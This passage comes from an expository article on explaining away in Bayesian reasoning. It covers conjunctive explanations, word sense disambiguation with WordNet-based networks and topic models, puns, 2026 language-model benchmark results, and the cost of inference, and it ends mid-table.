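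Given both signs, the probability that Moriarty was there is 0.922. Confirming that Smith was there lowers it to 0.915, so the hypotheses still compete. But the probability that both were there is 0.84, because the separate evidence for each man raises his probability more than the other man's presence lowers it.

A combination of hypotheses is never more probable than either hypothesis alone, so probability can't be the only reason to prefer it as an explanation. Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, a later paper with the same main title as the collection, ask when the added hypothesis is worth its cost. They adopt a measure from the statistician I. J. Good that rewards an explanation for making the evidence more probable and penalises it for being improbable itself. By this measure, adding B to A improves the explanation of E if

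P(E | A, B) / P(E | A) > 1 / √P(B | A)

The less probable B is given A, the more B must raise the probability of the evidence. B must make the evidence at least 1.4 times as probable if its own probability given A is 0.5, and at least about 3.2 times as probable if that probability is 0.1.

In Holmes's case, adding an earthquake to a burglary makes the alarm only 1.17 times as probable, far short of 3.2, so the burglary alone is a better explanation. In the earlier fire example, adding a spark to flammable material makes smoke 6.4 times as probable, so the two together are a better explanation. In Glass and Schupbach's own example, a man dies of an allergic reaction. "Jones put peanut oil in his drink" explains the death much better when combined with "the victim had a nut allergy." If nothing else in the drink could have caused the reaction, the death and the peanut oil already imply the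 allergy, so adding it doesn't make the explanation less probable given the death.

The square root comes from giving the penalty half weight. With no penalty, any addition that made the evidence even slightly more probable would count as an improvement. At full weight, the measure would be the posterior probability, and no addition could ever improve an explanation. Glass and Schupbach follow Good in choosing one half, but any weight between zero and one would satisfy their requirements, so the exact threshold is partly a matter of choice.

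Both kinds of argument for volcanism fit this condition. Evidence that can't be explained by an impact alone increases the left-hand side, and Renne and colleagues' finding that an impact may have intensified the eruptions reduces the right-hand side. Glass and Schupbach leave it to the scientists to decide whether the inequality holds.

The best conclusion can also be weaker than either hypothesis. After the alarm, a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.42, so Holmes shouldn't accept either, but the probability that at least one of them happened is 0.79. Schupbach's *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* gives the example of Parkinson's disease, which can result from a single gene variant, an environmental exposure such as pesticides, or a combination. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient's genes or history should conclude only that one of these is responsible.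 If tests later reveal both a susceptibility gene and years of exposure, the best explanation may be that both contributed.

### From "no longer needed" to "false"

People often reject a hypothesis, B, because another hypothesis, A, already accounts for the evidence. Whether this is justified depends on whether they are only declining to accept B or also concluding that it is false. Glass and Schupbach stress that accepting A alone leaves B open. Accepting "A and not B" adds the claim that B is false, which could itself be wrong.

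The probability of an independent cause returns to its prior once another cause fully explains the evidence. In the alarm example the prior was 0.10, so Holmes could reasonably assume there had been no burglary, but only because burglaries were rare. With priors of 0.9, a burglary was still 91 percent probable after he confirmed the earthquake, although the earthquake explained the alarm just as well.

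The same is true of a doctor who finds a disease that fully explains her patient's symptoms. Suppose a second, unrelated disease could also have caused them, and 30 percent of patients like this one have it. She should no longer treat the symptoms as evidence of the second disease, but the probability that the patient has it is still 30 percent. A test for it is still justified if that probability would have justified one before the symptoms appeared.

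## Word senses as competing explanations of an observed word

"Java" can mean an island or a kind of coffee. When the word turns up in a text, either meaning could account for it, much as a burglary or an earthquake could account for Holmes's alarm. Ciaramita and Johnson (2000), in *Explaining away ambiguity*, used this parallel to solve the computational linguistics problem of learning which kinds of thing each verb applies to from text without marked word senses.

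A word sense is one of the meanings that a word form can have. Selectional preference is the tendency of a verb to take, or "select for", arguments of certain semantic classes, as "drink" takes beverages and "pilot" takes vehicles. *Statistical models for the induction and use of selectional preferences* (Light and Greiff, 2002), a survey of this research, gives the example of a speech recogniser that has already identified "they ate" and can therefore prefer "peaches" to the similar-sounding "beaches". Ciaramita and Johnson considered only verbs and their direct objects.

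They took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms called synsets, each standing for one concept. Links run from broader concepts to narrower ones, such as from LIQUID to BEVERAGE (capitals mark classes). Light and Greiff report that WordNet has over 60,000 classes. A successor, Open English WordNet (2022), has 120,068 synsets. A word with several senses belongs to several synsets, so "java" appears under both COFFEE and ISLAND.

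The simplest way to learn a verb's preferences is to list the nouns that occur as its object and output every class they belong to. Given "drink water", this method outputs liquids as a class that "drink" selects for, but given "drink java", it also outputs islands, because "java" can mean the island as well as coffee.

Real text also contains errors. Abney and Light, in *Hiding a Semantic Hierarchy in a Markov Model* (1999), collected the objects of "eat" from 100 million words of British English. Parsing mistakes and metaphors put "tape" and "investment" among them, but each occurred only once, while "food" occurred 77 times. Ambiguity is harder to deal with because common words are often ambiguous. "Bread", which occurred 14 times, can also mean money.

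### Two earlier methods

Abney and Light devised a tiny example that Ciaramita and Johnson also used. A corpus contains "eat" four times, once each with "meat", "apple", "bagel" and "cheese". "Meat" is ambiguous because it can also mean the gist of something, as in "the meat of the argument". A simplified WordNet has these paths:

- COGNITION → ESSENCE → "idea", "meat"
- FOOD → FLESH → "meat"
- FOOD → FRUIT → "apple"
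- FOOD → BREAD → "bagel"
- FOOD → DAIRY → "cheese"

A person would conclude that "eat" selects for food and that "meat" means flesh here, because the other three words all name foods and nothing else suggests that people eat thoughts.

Resnik's *Selectional Preference and Sense Disambiguation* (1997) splits each occurrence of a word equally among all the classes it belongs to. "Meat" belongs to four classes, so COGNITION, ESSENCE, FOOD and FLESH each get a quarter. "Apple" belongs to two, so FRUIT and FOOD each get a half. FOOD gets 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 7/4 out of a total of 4, or 0.44, and COGNITION gets 1/4 out of 4, or 0.06.

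Resnik expected such leftovers to do little harm, because different words are ambiguous in different ways. In the version of WordNet he used, "coffee" belonged to 13 classes and "wine" to 16. "Drink coffee" and "drink wine" therefore add 1/13 and 1/16 to BEVERAGE, which contains both words, while a class containing only one of them gets only one of these amounts. With enough words, the right classes accumulate credit and the rest is scattered. Resnik then compares each class's share with how common the class is among the objects of all verbs:

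association of verb v with class c = P(c | v) × log [P(c | v) / P(c)] / S(v)

S(v) is the sum of the numerators over all classes. A class scores highly if it is much more common with this verb than elsewhere.

However, the method never revises how it divided an ambiguous word, which matters when the word is frequent. If "meat" occurred 45 times in the small example and the other words still occurred once each, COGNITION would get 0.23 and FOOD only 0.27.

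Abney and Light instead used a hidden Markov model, which generates data through a series of unobserved random steps. Each verb has its own model. To produce an object of the verb, the model starts at the top of the hierarchy, chooses a branch at random at each level until it reaches a word sense, and then outputs a word with that sense. Training adjusts the branch probabilities to make the observed words as probable as possible. They hoped this would also disambiguate the words.

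The example shows why it doesn't. Let t be the probability that the model takes the COGNITION branch and outputs "meat". The best possible fit gives each of the four words a probability of 1/4, so the probability of taking the FOOD branch and outputting "meat" must be 1/4 − t. Any t from 0 to 1/4 allows this, so infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly. The sensible one is t = 0, but Ciaramita and Johnson show one with t = 1/8, in which half the occurrences of "meat" mean "gist".

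The standard training procedure, expectation–maximisation, doesn't move between these solutions. It uses the current probabilities to estimate how often each path produced each word, then resets the probabilities to match. If t is 1/8, it attributes half of "meat" to COGNITION, which is half a word out of four, so the new t is again 1/8. If training starts with even weights at every branch, it settles after one round at t = 1/6 and attributes two thirds of "meat" to the wrong sense. Abney and Light write that there is "no pressure in the model" towards a single sense.

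They tried to create that pressure by mixing an even distribution into the branch probabilities of each class. The even distribution gets a weight of 1 / (c + 1), where c is the estimated number of words that came through the class. If half of "meat" came through COGNITION, this weight is 2/3 for COGNITION and 2/9 for FOOD. Much of COGNITION's probability then goes to concepts that never occurred with "eat", so COGNITION fits the data badly and training shifts "meat" towards FLESH.

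This works in the example but introduces new biases. Suppose "meat" is the only word observed and also has a sense under FOOD that refers to part of a plant. Two of its three senses are under FOOD, so the method favours FOOD, although one ambiguous word is not evidence for it. The method also favours senses that are closer to the top or that lie below classes with fewer branches. Abney and Light added a correction for each of these biases, but the model still did no better than Resnik's.

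### Java and water

As Light and Greiff explain, Ciaramita and Johnson changed the question from how strongly a verb selects for a class to how likely it is that the verb selects for the class at all. The answer is yes or no for each class, and it can be yes for several classes.

In their introductory network for "drink", the node ISLAND is true if the verb selects for islands, and BEVERAGE is true if it selects for beverages. Both have arrows to "java", which is therefore a collider, but only BEVERAGE has an arrow to "water". The two classes are independent, and each has a prior of 0.01. "Java" occurs with probability 0.99 if at least one of them is true and 0.01 if neither is. "Water" occurs with probability 0.99 if BEVERAGE is true and 0.01 if it isn't. (The table printed in the paper swaps two entries for "water", but the text and results require these values.)

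| ISLAND | BEVERAGE | Prior | P("java") | Posterior after "java" | P("water") | Posterior after both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9801 | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 | 0.332 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| yes | no | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.332 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| no | yes | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.332 | 0.99 | 0.971 |
| yes | yes | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.010 |

In the first row neither class is true, so only the 0.01 chance of a stray occurrence remains. Summing the rows in which a class is true gives the probability of that class. Observing "java" raises the probabilities of ISLAND and BEVERAGE from 0.01 to 0.34 each. Observing "water" as well raises the probability of BEVERAGE to 0.98 and lowers that of ISLAND to 0.02.

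"Water" lowers the probability of ISLAND only because "java" has also occurred. If the corpus contained only "drink water", the probability of ISLAND would stay at its prior of 0.01. If BEVERAGE were certain, the probability of ISLAND would return exactly to that prior, since "java" is equally probable whether one class is true or both are.

### Building the network from WordNet

The full model applies the same rule throughout WordNet. Every synset and every word is a node, with arrows from broader classes to narrower ones and from synsets to their words. The conditional probability tables need only two numbers, "likely" and "unlikely", which sum to 1:

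- A class with no parents is true with the "unlikely" probability.
- Any other node is true with the "likely" probability if at least one of its parents is true.
- If none of its parents is true, it is true with the "unlikely" probability.

A verb that selects for FOOD probably also selects for FRUIT, and if it does, it can probably take "apple" as its object. The program sets the words that occurred with the verb to true and leaves all other words unset, because setting "idea" to false would treat its absence from four sentences as evidence that it can't be the object of "eat".

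With values of 0.99 and 0.01, adding the four words of the "eat" example one at a time gives these probabilities:

| Words observed with "eat" | COGNITION | FOOD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| "meat" | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| "meat", "apple" | 0.028 | 0.926 |
| "meat", "apple", "bagel" | 0.0105 | 0.998 |
| "meat", "apple", "bagel", "cheese" | 0.0101 | above 0.999 |

"Meat" alone supports both classes equally, which is right, since nothing yet favours either sense. Adding "apple" removes most of the support for COGNITION, and after all four words the probability of COGNITION is almost back to its prior. Ciaramita and Johnson report the same 0.0101 for COGNITION. They give 0.9899 for FOOD, which is 1 minus the figure for COGNITION, but the two classes aren't exclusive, so their probabilities need not sum to 1. Their own rule gives a value above 0.999 for FOOD.

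The same calculation separates the two senses of "meat", which Resnik's method credits equally. FLESH ends up above 0.999 and ESSENCE at 0.02.

Under this rule, a class can be true either because its parent is or by chance, so priors rise with distance from the top, from 0.01 for COGNITION to about 0.020 for ESSENCE and about 0.029 for a class below that. To correct this, Ciaramita and Johnson adjusted the tables to give all classes roughly the same prior. They also built a separate, smaller network for each verb because one for all of WordNet was too large to compute with.

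In the real WordNet, "meat" has a third sense, the edible kernel of a nut. Light and Greiff point out that if the objects of "eat" included other words for flesh and other words for kernels, the probabilities of both classes would rise and the probability of the "gist" sense would fall. The verb can select for flesh and kernels at once.

### What the low priors contribute

Ciaramita and Johnson remark that explaining away "seems to depend on the specification of the prior probabilities". In the java network, the prior probability that "drink" selects only for islands is 0.0099, but the probability that it selects for both islands and beverages is 0.0001. They conclude that the priors favour simple explanations, and that this produces explaining away.

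To test this, we can give both classes a prior of 0.5. Each of the four combinations then has a prior of 0.25, so the network no longer favours one class over two. Explaining away still occurs, since "Java" raises the probability of ISLAND to 0.66 and "water" then lowers it to 0.50.

| Prior of each class | ISLAND after "java" | ISLAND after "java" and "water" | BEVERAGE after both words |
|---|---|---|---|
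| 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |

As with any two independent causes, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the priors. The product synergy for "java" is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.99 × 0.99 = −0.97. The priors matter for this program mainly because they determine how low the probability ends up. With priors of 0.5, "beverages only" and "beverages and islands" are equally probable given the two words, so the program couldn't conclude that people don't drink islands. With a low prior, it can. Ciaramita and Johnson are therefore right that their program needs a low prior, but wrong to make explaining away itself depend on it.

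They defend the low prior by noting that there are many concepts, so any particular one is unlikely. That is reasonable for a verb like "drink" but less so for "make", which, as Light and Greiff note, has no strong preference for any sort of object. The prior also suits narrow classes better than broad ones such as ENTITY, which covers the objects of a great many verbs.

Ciaramita and Johnson also suspected that adding priors to Abney and Light's hidden Markov model would make one or a few of its many solutions more probable than the rest. Those solutions fit the data equally well, so the choice among them would depend on the priors.

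### From the verb to a particular sentence

The nodes in this network describe verbs, so finding the sense of a word in a particular sentence takes a second step. Resnik's version scores each sense by the highest association between the verb and any class above that sense, then picks the highest-scoring sense. "Letter" can mean a written message, a character of the alphabet or an American school sports award. Of the word's 19 classes, WRITING has the strongest association with "write", so the method picks the written message, the only sense in that class. With "leave town", two senses of "town" tie, because the administrative district and the geographical area both get their score from LOCATION.

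The second step in Abney and Light's model is to infer which path probably produced the word. If the model is poorly trained, the result is poor. With t = 1/8, FOOD has an overall probability of 7/8, but "meat" in "eat meat" is still equally likely to mean flesh or gist. With Ciaramita and Johnson's network, one can choose the sense with the more probable node, which is clearly FLESH.

But these probabilities don't measure how often each sense occurs. Suppose a corpus contains "love" with "java", "water", "espresso", "Bali" and "Jamaica". With the original priors and two unambiguous words supporting each class, ISLAND and BEVERAGE both reach 0.99. This is correct for "love", which can take either kind of object, but "they love Java" remains as ambiguous as before.

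Other words in the sentence then have to determine the sense. Erk and Herbelot (2020), in *How to marry a star*, give the example "A player was holding a bat". People can hold both animals and sticks, so the verb alone leaves the two senses of "bat" equally probable in the model. Once the model includes two topics, baseball and Gothic horror, "player" makes baseball more likely, and the probability of the stick rises to between 0.75 and 0.93, depending on how strongly the model expects a sentence to keep to one topic. Sometimes the verb is ambiguous too. In "She drew a blade", the verb could mean "sketched" or "pulled out", and the noun could be a weapon or a piece of grass, so the sense of each word helps determine the sense of the other.

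Explaining away can also operate at this level if the nodes describe a passage instead of a verb. In *Soft Word Sense Disambiguation* (2003), Ramakrishnan, Prithviraj and colleagues built such a network from WordNet, an idea they credit to Janyce Wiebe and colleagues. Each synset is either present in the passage or absent, and words depend on their synsets through a noisy-OR. The program marks the passage's words as present and ranks each word's senses by probability. The senses don't have to exclude each other. In a passage about a Colorado bank with $320 million in assets, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider the financial institution and the building it occupies equally relevant.

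### Puns

A pun needs two senses at once. *The Effect of Salience on Chinese Pun Comprehension* quotes the example "During branding, cowboys have sore calves", in which "calves" has to mean both young cattle and parts of the leg. "Branding" supports the first sense and "sore" the second.

Suppose the numbers are the same as in the java network. Each sense has a prior of 0.01, "calves" depends on both senses as "java" did on its two classes, and each of the other two words depends on one sense as "water" did on BEVERAGE.

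| Words taken into account | Cattle | Legs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calves" | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.003 |
| "calves", "branding" | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "calves", "branding", "sore" | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.33 |

"Branding" explains away the leg sense, and "sore" raises its probability again. But the probability that the speaker means both senses is still only one third, because the priors make two senses together very unlikely. Such priors are sensible for ordinary speech but not for a comedian's act. If the listener instead gives both senses together the same prior probability as each sense alone (0.0099), the same three words raise the probability of both to 0.98.

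A model with a single variable for the sense can't represent this conclusion. Erk and Herbelot's main example is "The astronomer married the star". "Married" usually takes a person as its object, while "astronomer" suggests a topic in which stars are suns. Their model gives the person sense a probability of 0.80 and the sun sense 0.20, or 0.53 and 0.47 when it is set to favor sentences that keep more strictly to one topic. These probabilities represent uncertainty about which sense is meant, but in a pun both are. Erk and Herbelot acknowledge this limitation when discussing the verb "leave", saying that their model has "an OR over senses" where there should intuitively be an AND.

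A model that allows only one sense at a time can still detect that different words support different senses. Kao, Levy and Goodman (2013), in *The Funny Thing About Incongruity*, studied puns on words that sound alike, such as "The magician got so mad he pulled his hare out." Their model gives the sentence one topic, "hare" or "hair", and treats each word as either related to the topic or irrelevant to it. It then scores the sentence's ambiguity, which is high if the two topics are about equally probable, and its distinctiveness, which is high if different words support each topic.

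Replacing "magician" with "professor" spoils the joke but barely changes the ambiguity score, from 0.570 to 0.575. Distinctiveness falls from 3.4 to 2.7 because "magician" supported "hare". Across 235 sentences, both scores helped predict how funny people found each one, though together they accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation.

Programs that identify word senses are usually designed to find one intended meaning per word. Miller and Gurevych (2015), in *Automatic disambiguation of English puns*, adapted several of them to return the two highest-scoring senses. Because WordNet divides senses very finely, the top two may differ only slightly. Their most successful version therefore broke ties for second place by choosing a sense far from the first in WordNet. It found both meanings in 14 percent of the puns, compared with 9 percent for random guessing and 13 percent for always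 choosing the two most common senses.

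## How well the word-sense network worked, and later models

Ciaramita and Johnson ran their program on about 1.3 million verb–object pairs from the *San Jose Mercury* newspaper. For the verb "maneuver", it ranked VEHICLE first, with a probability of 0.9995, and ships and aircraft close behind. LAW and PHILOSOPHY were near the bottom at 0.10, the same as their prior probability.

That ranking looks sensible, but it cannot be scored directly because nobody has a full list of the classes each verb selects for. Researchers therefore test such programs on how well they pick the right sense of a verb's object.

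### The disambiguation test

Ciaramita and Johnson used the same test as Resnik and as Abney and Light. The training data were verb–object pairs from four fifths of the Brown corpus, a balanced collection of about a million words of American English. The test pairs came from the remaining fifth, in which WordNet researchers had marked the sense of each word by hand.

| Method | Correct senses |
|---|---|
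| Random choice among the word's senses | 28.5% |
| Abney and Light's hidden Markov model, smoothed | 35.6% |
| Abney and Light's hidden Markov model, balanced | 42.3% |
| Resnik's method | 44.3% |
| Bayesian network, unbalanced | 45.6% |
| Bayesian network, balanced | 51.4% |
| Always the commonest sense | 82.5% |

The network did better than the earlier methods, but the rule in the last row, which ignores the verb and always picks the most common sense, beat the best method that uses the verb by 31 points. The comparison is a little unfair, since finding the most common sense requires text with the senses already marked, which the other methods don't need. Still, it shows how much more common some senses of a word are than others. The balanced network starts all classes at about the same prior, so it lacks the most useful single fact about an ambiguous word, which is how common each sense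 is.

Without balancing, the network beat Resnik's method by only 1.3 points. Balancing added another 5.8, partly because Ciaramita and Johnson set "likely" and "unlikely" to 0.9 and 0.1 in the test, instead of the 0.99 and 0.01 of their worked example. With these values, a class at the top of the hierarchy has a prior of 0.10, a class just below it 0.18, and a class five levels down 0.37 (if each class has one parent). An unbalanced network therefore assigns a higher prior to whichever sense lies deeper in WordNet, regardless of the text. Much of the improvement over Resnik came from removing this bias, which the network's design had introduced. Abney and Light's model gained a similar amount, 6.7 points, when they balanced it.

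The test values also make explaining away weaker. In the java network, seeing "water" after "java" lowered the probability of ISLAND from 0.34 to 0.02. With the test values of 0.9 and 0.1, it falls only from 0.36 to 0.17, still well above its prior of 0.10. The average verb in the training data also had only 3.3 different objects, so there were often few unambiguous words to help explain away competing senses.

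It is hard to say how much explaining away contributed to the final score, because nobody ran the network with explaining away switched off and everything else unchanged. Resnik's method also differs from the network in other ways. For instance, it takes into account how common each class is among the objects of all verbs, which the network doesn't do. Ciaramita and Johnson give neither the number of test pairs nor a margin of error, so a gap of 1.3 points could be due to chance.

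### Word counts and noisy text

The network records whether a noun occurred with a verb, but not how often. On the Brown corpus, where each object occurred 1.3 times on average, a version with a separate node for every occurrence scored exactly the same.

When Ciaramita and Johnson trained the network on the newspaper instead, accuracy on the same test fell to 35.8 percent, although the newspaper supplied far more data. They noted that recent news differs from the older and more varied Brown corpus. They also suspected that word counts were crucial in the richer but noisier newspaper data, where they could not use the version with one node per occurrence.

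A short calculation shows how noise could do this. A top-level class might have a prior of 0.1 and contain a noun that belongs to no other class. If that noun occurs with the verb, it multiplies the odds of the class by nine (0.9 against 0.1). The prior odds are 1 to 9, so one stray noun, perhaps from a parsing mistake, raises the probability of the class to 0.5, and a second such noun raises it to 0.9. Two correct nouns that each occurred a hundred times would raise it no further. In a large corpus, many classes will have a few stray nouns.

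Explaining away does not help here, because no other class can explain a stray noun that has only one sense. The network's only alternative explanation is the 0.1 chance that the noun occurs without any class causing it, which works like a leak probability.

### Networks for a passage

Charniak and Robert Goldman had already put word senses into Bayesian networks for story understanding, and Janyce Wiebe and colleagues had also used word senses in Bayesian networks in 1998, in work that Ramakrishnan and colleagues later took up. In a network for a story, a hypothesis about what a character is doing can change the probability of a word sense, and vice versa.

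Later papers that cite Ciaramita and Johnson include Carsten Brockmann and Mirella Lapata's comparison of methods for learning selectional preferences, and a model of word senses by Jordan Boyd-Graber, David Blei and Xiaojin Zhu. The second is a topic model, a type of model that treats the competition between senses differently.

### One topic per occurrence

In these models, a topic is a probability distribution over words. A topic about finance gives high probability to "loan" and "federal", and one about the countryside to "stream" and "meadow". *Topics in Semantic Representation* (Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes how such a model generates a document. Each document has its own mix of topics. For each word, the model picks a topic at random from the mix, then a word at random from that topic. Given only the words, a program can infer which topics probably produced them.

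In *Probabilistic Topic Models*, Steyvers and Griffiths use an example with two topics. The money topic gives equal probability to "money", "loan" and "bank", and the river topic gives equal probability to "river", "stream" and "bank". They stress that a word can belong to more than one topic, which lets the model handle ambiguous words. But each occurrence of "bank" comes from exactly one topic, so its two possible meanings exclude each other.

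To see how context changes the topics' probabilities, suppose each topic assigns a probability of 0.32 to each of its own three words and 0.02 to each of the other topic's two remaining words. Suppose also that the topics are equally probable at first and that all the words in a sentence share one topic, a simplification Griffiths and colleagues also make.

| Words observed | Money | River |
|---|---|---|
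| "bank" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "bank", "stream" | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| "bank", "stream", "loan" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "stream" | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The two topics here are values of one variable, so their probabilities must sum to 1 and any evidence for one counts against the other. In the second row, "stream" supports the river topic and therefore makes the money topic improbable. This looks like explaining away, but the last row shows that "stream" lowers the probability of the money topic by the same amount when "bank" hasn't occurred. In the java network, "water" lowered the probability of ISLAND only if "java" had also occurred.

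Griffiths and colleagues used this constraint to explain an effect from psychology. People recognise "doctor" as a word more quickly if they have just read "nurse", but an unrelated word such as "hockey" can slow them down. Older models, in which activation spreads between linked words, needed inhibitory links between all pairs of unrelated words to reproduce the slowing. In a topic model trained on school texts, the probability of "doctor" is 0.000334. After "nurse" it is 0.0071, about 21 times the original value, and after "hockey" it is 0.000081, about a quarter of the original. "Hockey" makes a sports topic more probable, which leaves less probability for the medical ones.

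The full model drops the assumption of one topic per sentence. An occurrence of a word then belongs to topic j with a probability proportional to

P(word | topic j) × (nⱼ + α)

Here nⱼ is the number of other words in the document that currently belong to topic j, and α is a small count added to every topic so that none is ruled out from the start. "Bank" is equally probable under both topics, so its topic depends on the other words in the document. If six of them belong to the river topic and two to the money topic, and α is 1, this "bank" belongs to the river topic with probability 7/10. The next "bank" in the same document can still belong to the money topic, and one of Steyvers and Griffiths's example documents uses the word both ways.

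The program finds topics from which words occur in the same documents, so a topic isn't quite the same as a word sense. Griffiths and colleagues note that several topics may use a word in the same sense. But topics sometimes match senses well. In a model with 300 topics, "play" had a high probability in one topic about music, one about literature and the stage, and one about ball games. The program assigned "play" to the music topic in a passage about the jazz musician Bix Beiderbecke, because the passage also contained words such as "music" and "piano".

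### Topics built from WordNet

*Linguistic Extensions of Topic Models* (Boyd-Graber, 2010) expands a topic model for identifying word senses that Boyd-Graber published with Blei and Zhu in 2007. The model replaces each topic's list of words with Abney and Light's random walk down WordNet, and each topic has its own branch probabilities. It assigns each occurrence of a word one topic and one path, and the path determines the word's sense.

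His example is "colt", which can be a young male horse or a revolver. One path to the word runs through animals and the other through artifacts. If a document also contains "six-shooter" and "smoothbore", its words tend to belong to a topic in which the paths to firearms are probable, so "colt" probably means the revolver.

The branch probabilities have a prior, which is close to what Ciaramita and Johnson had suggested adding to Abney and Light's model. If N other words in a topic have passed through a class and n of them took a certain branch, the probability of taking that branch is

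(n + S × τ) / (N + S)

where τ is the branch's prior probability and S sets how heavily the prior counts. Suppose that 20 words have reached the point where animals and artifacts divide, 18 went to artifacts, and the prior is even. With S = 10, the probability of the artifact branch is 23/30, or about 0.77. With S = 100 it is only 0.57. Boyd-Graber compares the choice of S to the balancing that Abney and Light had needed. He set τ from word frequencies in a corpus instead of making it even, but each sense of an ambiguous word counted with the word's full frequency, so this still didn't tell the program which sense of the word was commonest.

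The program has to revise a word's topic and its path together. If it changed only the topic, a "colt" currently interpreted as a gun would keep that sense when it moved to a topic about farms. That move would be improbable, so the program might never reach the better interpretation, which changes both the topic and the sense.

Boyd-Graber found that disambiguation improved with more topics. He also describes the lack of local context as a recurring problem for these models, which ignore word order and so give the verb next to a noun no more weight than a word three paragraphs away. Ciaramita and Johnson's network has the opposite limitation because it uses only the verb.

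*Knowledge-based Word Sense Disambiguation using Topic Models* (2018) replaced the topics with WordNet senses, so each document has a mix of senses. A prior based on WordNet's links lets related senses occur together. On five standard tests, the model outperformed the best earlier systems that relied on knowledge bases like WordNet.

### Word sense disambiguation in 2026

Large language models now do this task far better, at least when they choose from a list of senses. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) gave 57 models a test of 4,861 items. Each item showed a marked word in context and WordNet's definitions of its possible senses, and the model had to choose the best one. The table also shows the scores when a coarser list merges WordNet's closest senses.

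| System | WordNet senses | Coarser senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6% | 98.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| ConSeC, a specialised system from 2021 | 84.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 92.3% |
| Always the commonest sense | 61.6% | 76.6% |

The differences among the top three are too small to be statistically reliable. None of these figures is comparable with the 51.4 percent from 2000, because that test covered only the objects of verbs and the network had only the verb as context, while these models get whole sentences and definitions.

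Progress has been fast even on similar tests. In 2025 Meconi and colleagues gave GPT-4o and a human expert 400 items from an earlier version of this test. The model scored 82.5 and the expert 91.25.

Part of the improvement comes from correcting the answer key. The same answers from GPT-5.5 score 85.4 percent against the original labels, 91.8 percent against a corrected version from 2022, and 95.6 percent against the labels that Philippov and colleagues use. For the latest correction, three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 items, relabelling 211 and removing 56. The items were selected because versions of GPT-5.5 gave answers that differed from the old label, so a correction could only help answers that some model had already given. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the selection, gained 3.3 points from the new labels, almost as much as the 3.8 points GPT-5.5 gained.

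Most of the remaining errors involve very fine distinctions. WordNet separates a "week" that starts on a Sunday from any seven days in a row, and has one sense of "however" for concession and another for contrast. The three lexicographers all chose the same sense for only 124 of the 363 items. On the reviewed items that stayed in the test, accuracy with WordNet's senses was about 66 percent.

Models do worse when they aren't given a word's possible senses. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) tested six older open models on 20 ambiguous words with clearly distinct senses. The best model picked the right sense from a list 97 percent of the time. The researchers then asked the models whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. When the models explained their reasoning first, they averaged 78.5 percent without a list of senses and 84.9 percent with one. Many of the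 errors came from dividing meanings too finely. One model treated a sports club and an administrative one as different senses of "club", while human annotators counted both as an organised group. Zhou and colleagues add that a list also gives the models extra information about the word, so knowing how finely to divide its meanings may not account for the whole gain. Finding a word's senses from text alone is a separate task called word sense induction, which is still unsolved according to the title of a March 2026 paper, *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*.

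Rare senses are also difficult. In *BALANCER*, Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough (2026) give the example of a rocket engineer saying that an ignition problem delayed the "final shot". A model could take "shot" to mean the firing of a weapon, because that sense is much more common than a launch attempt. When they trained small models on general text labeled with word senses, the models improved on ordinary tests but got worse on two sets of hard and rare cases.

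Their remedy is to collect the same number of example sentences for every plausible sense, two per sense in English, and give them to the model before it chooses. This produced the best results so far on both hard sets, although the models they used, such as GPT-4o, were no longer new. The idea resembles Ciaramita and Johnson's balancing, since both keep a sense from winning merely because it started with an advantage. In the old network, that advantage came from a sense's position in WordNet and was unrelated to how probable the sense was. Here it comes from how common the sense is, and common senses really are more probable, so removing the advantage helps with rare senses but could lower accuracy on ordinary text.

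### Evidence from inside the models

These scores don't show how a language model chooses a sense. A topic model can use "stream" to choose the right meaning of "bank" without explaining away, and always choosing the most common sense does fairly well without using context. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish these methods from explaining away, because the model must pick one sense even when it assigns high probability to several.

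No study yet appears to show explaining away inside a language model as it disambiguates words. The closest work traces where in the model the meanings separate. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, examined three models, from the small GPT-2 to one with 32 billion parameters. A language model processes text in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers to represent each word. When the same word was used with two different meanings, its two representations differed most in the middle layers, then became more alike again towards the end. The models' next-word predictions nevertheless differed most in the final layers.

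Scott and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They found that the small differences left in the late layers determine the predictions. The models therefore carry the distinction between meanings through to the end, but this does not establish that one meaning loses support because the other accounts for the word.

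To test for that, a researcher would need to measure internal support for each sense separately, without forcing the two values to sum to 1. In the java example, "water" should then reduce support for the island when "java" is present and leave that support unchanged when "java" is absent.

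## Why explaining away makes inference expensive

Ciaramita and Johnson gave each verb its own small network because a single network for all of WordNet was too large to compute with. Explaining away is a large part of why inference in a network that size is so hard. We can assess an effect's independent causes one at a time until we observe the effect. Then the causes become dependent on each other, and we have to consider them in combination.

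### Separate probabilities are not enough

Suppose that a burglary and an earthquake each have a prior of 0.1, that either always triggers the alarm, and that nothing else can. The alarm then sounds with probability 0.19. Once it has sounded, each cause has a posterior of 0.1 / 0.19, or 0.526. Both figures are correct, but multiplying them as if the causes were still independent gives the wrong probability for every combination:

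| Burglary | Earthquake | True posterior | Product of separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.224 |
| yes | no | 0.474 | 0.249 |
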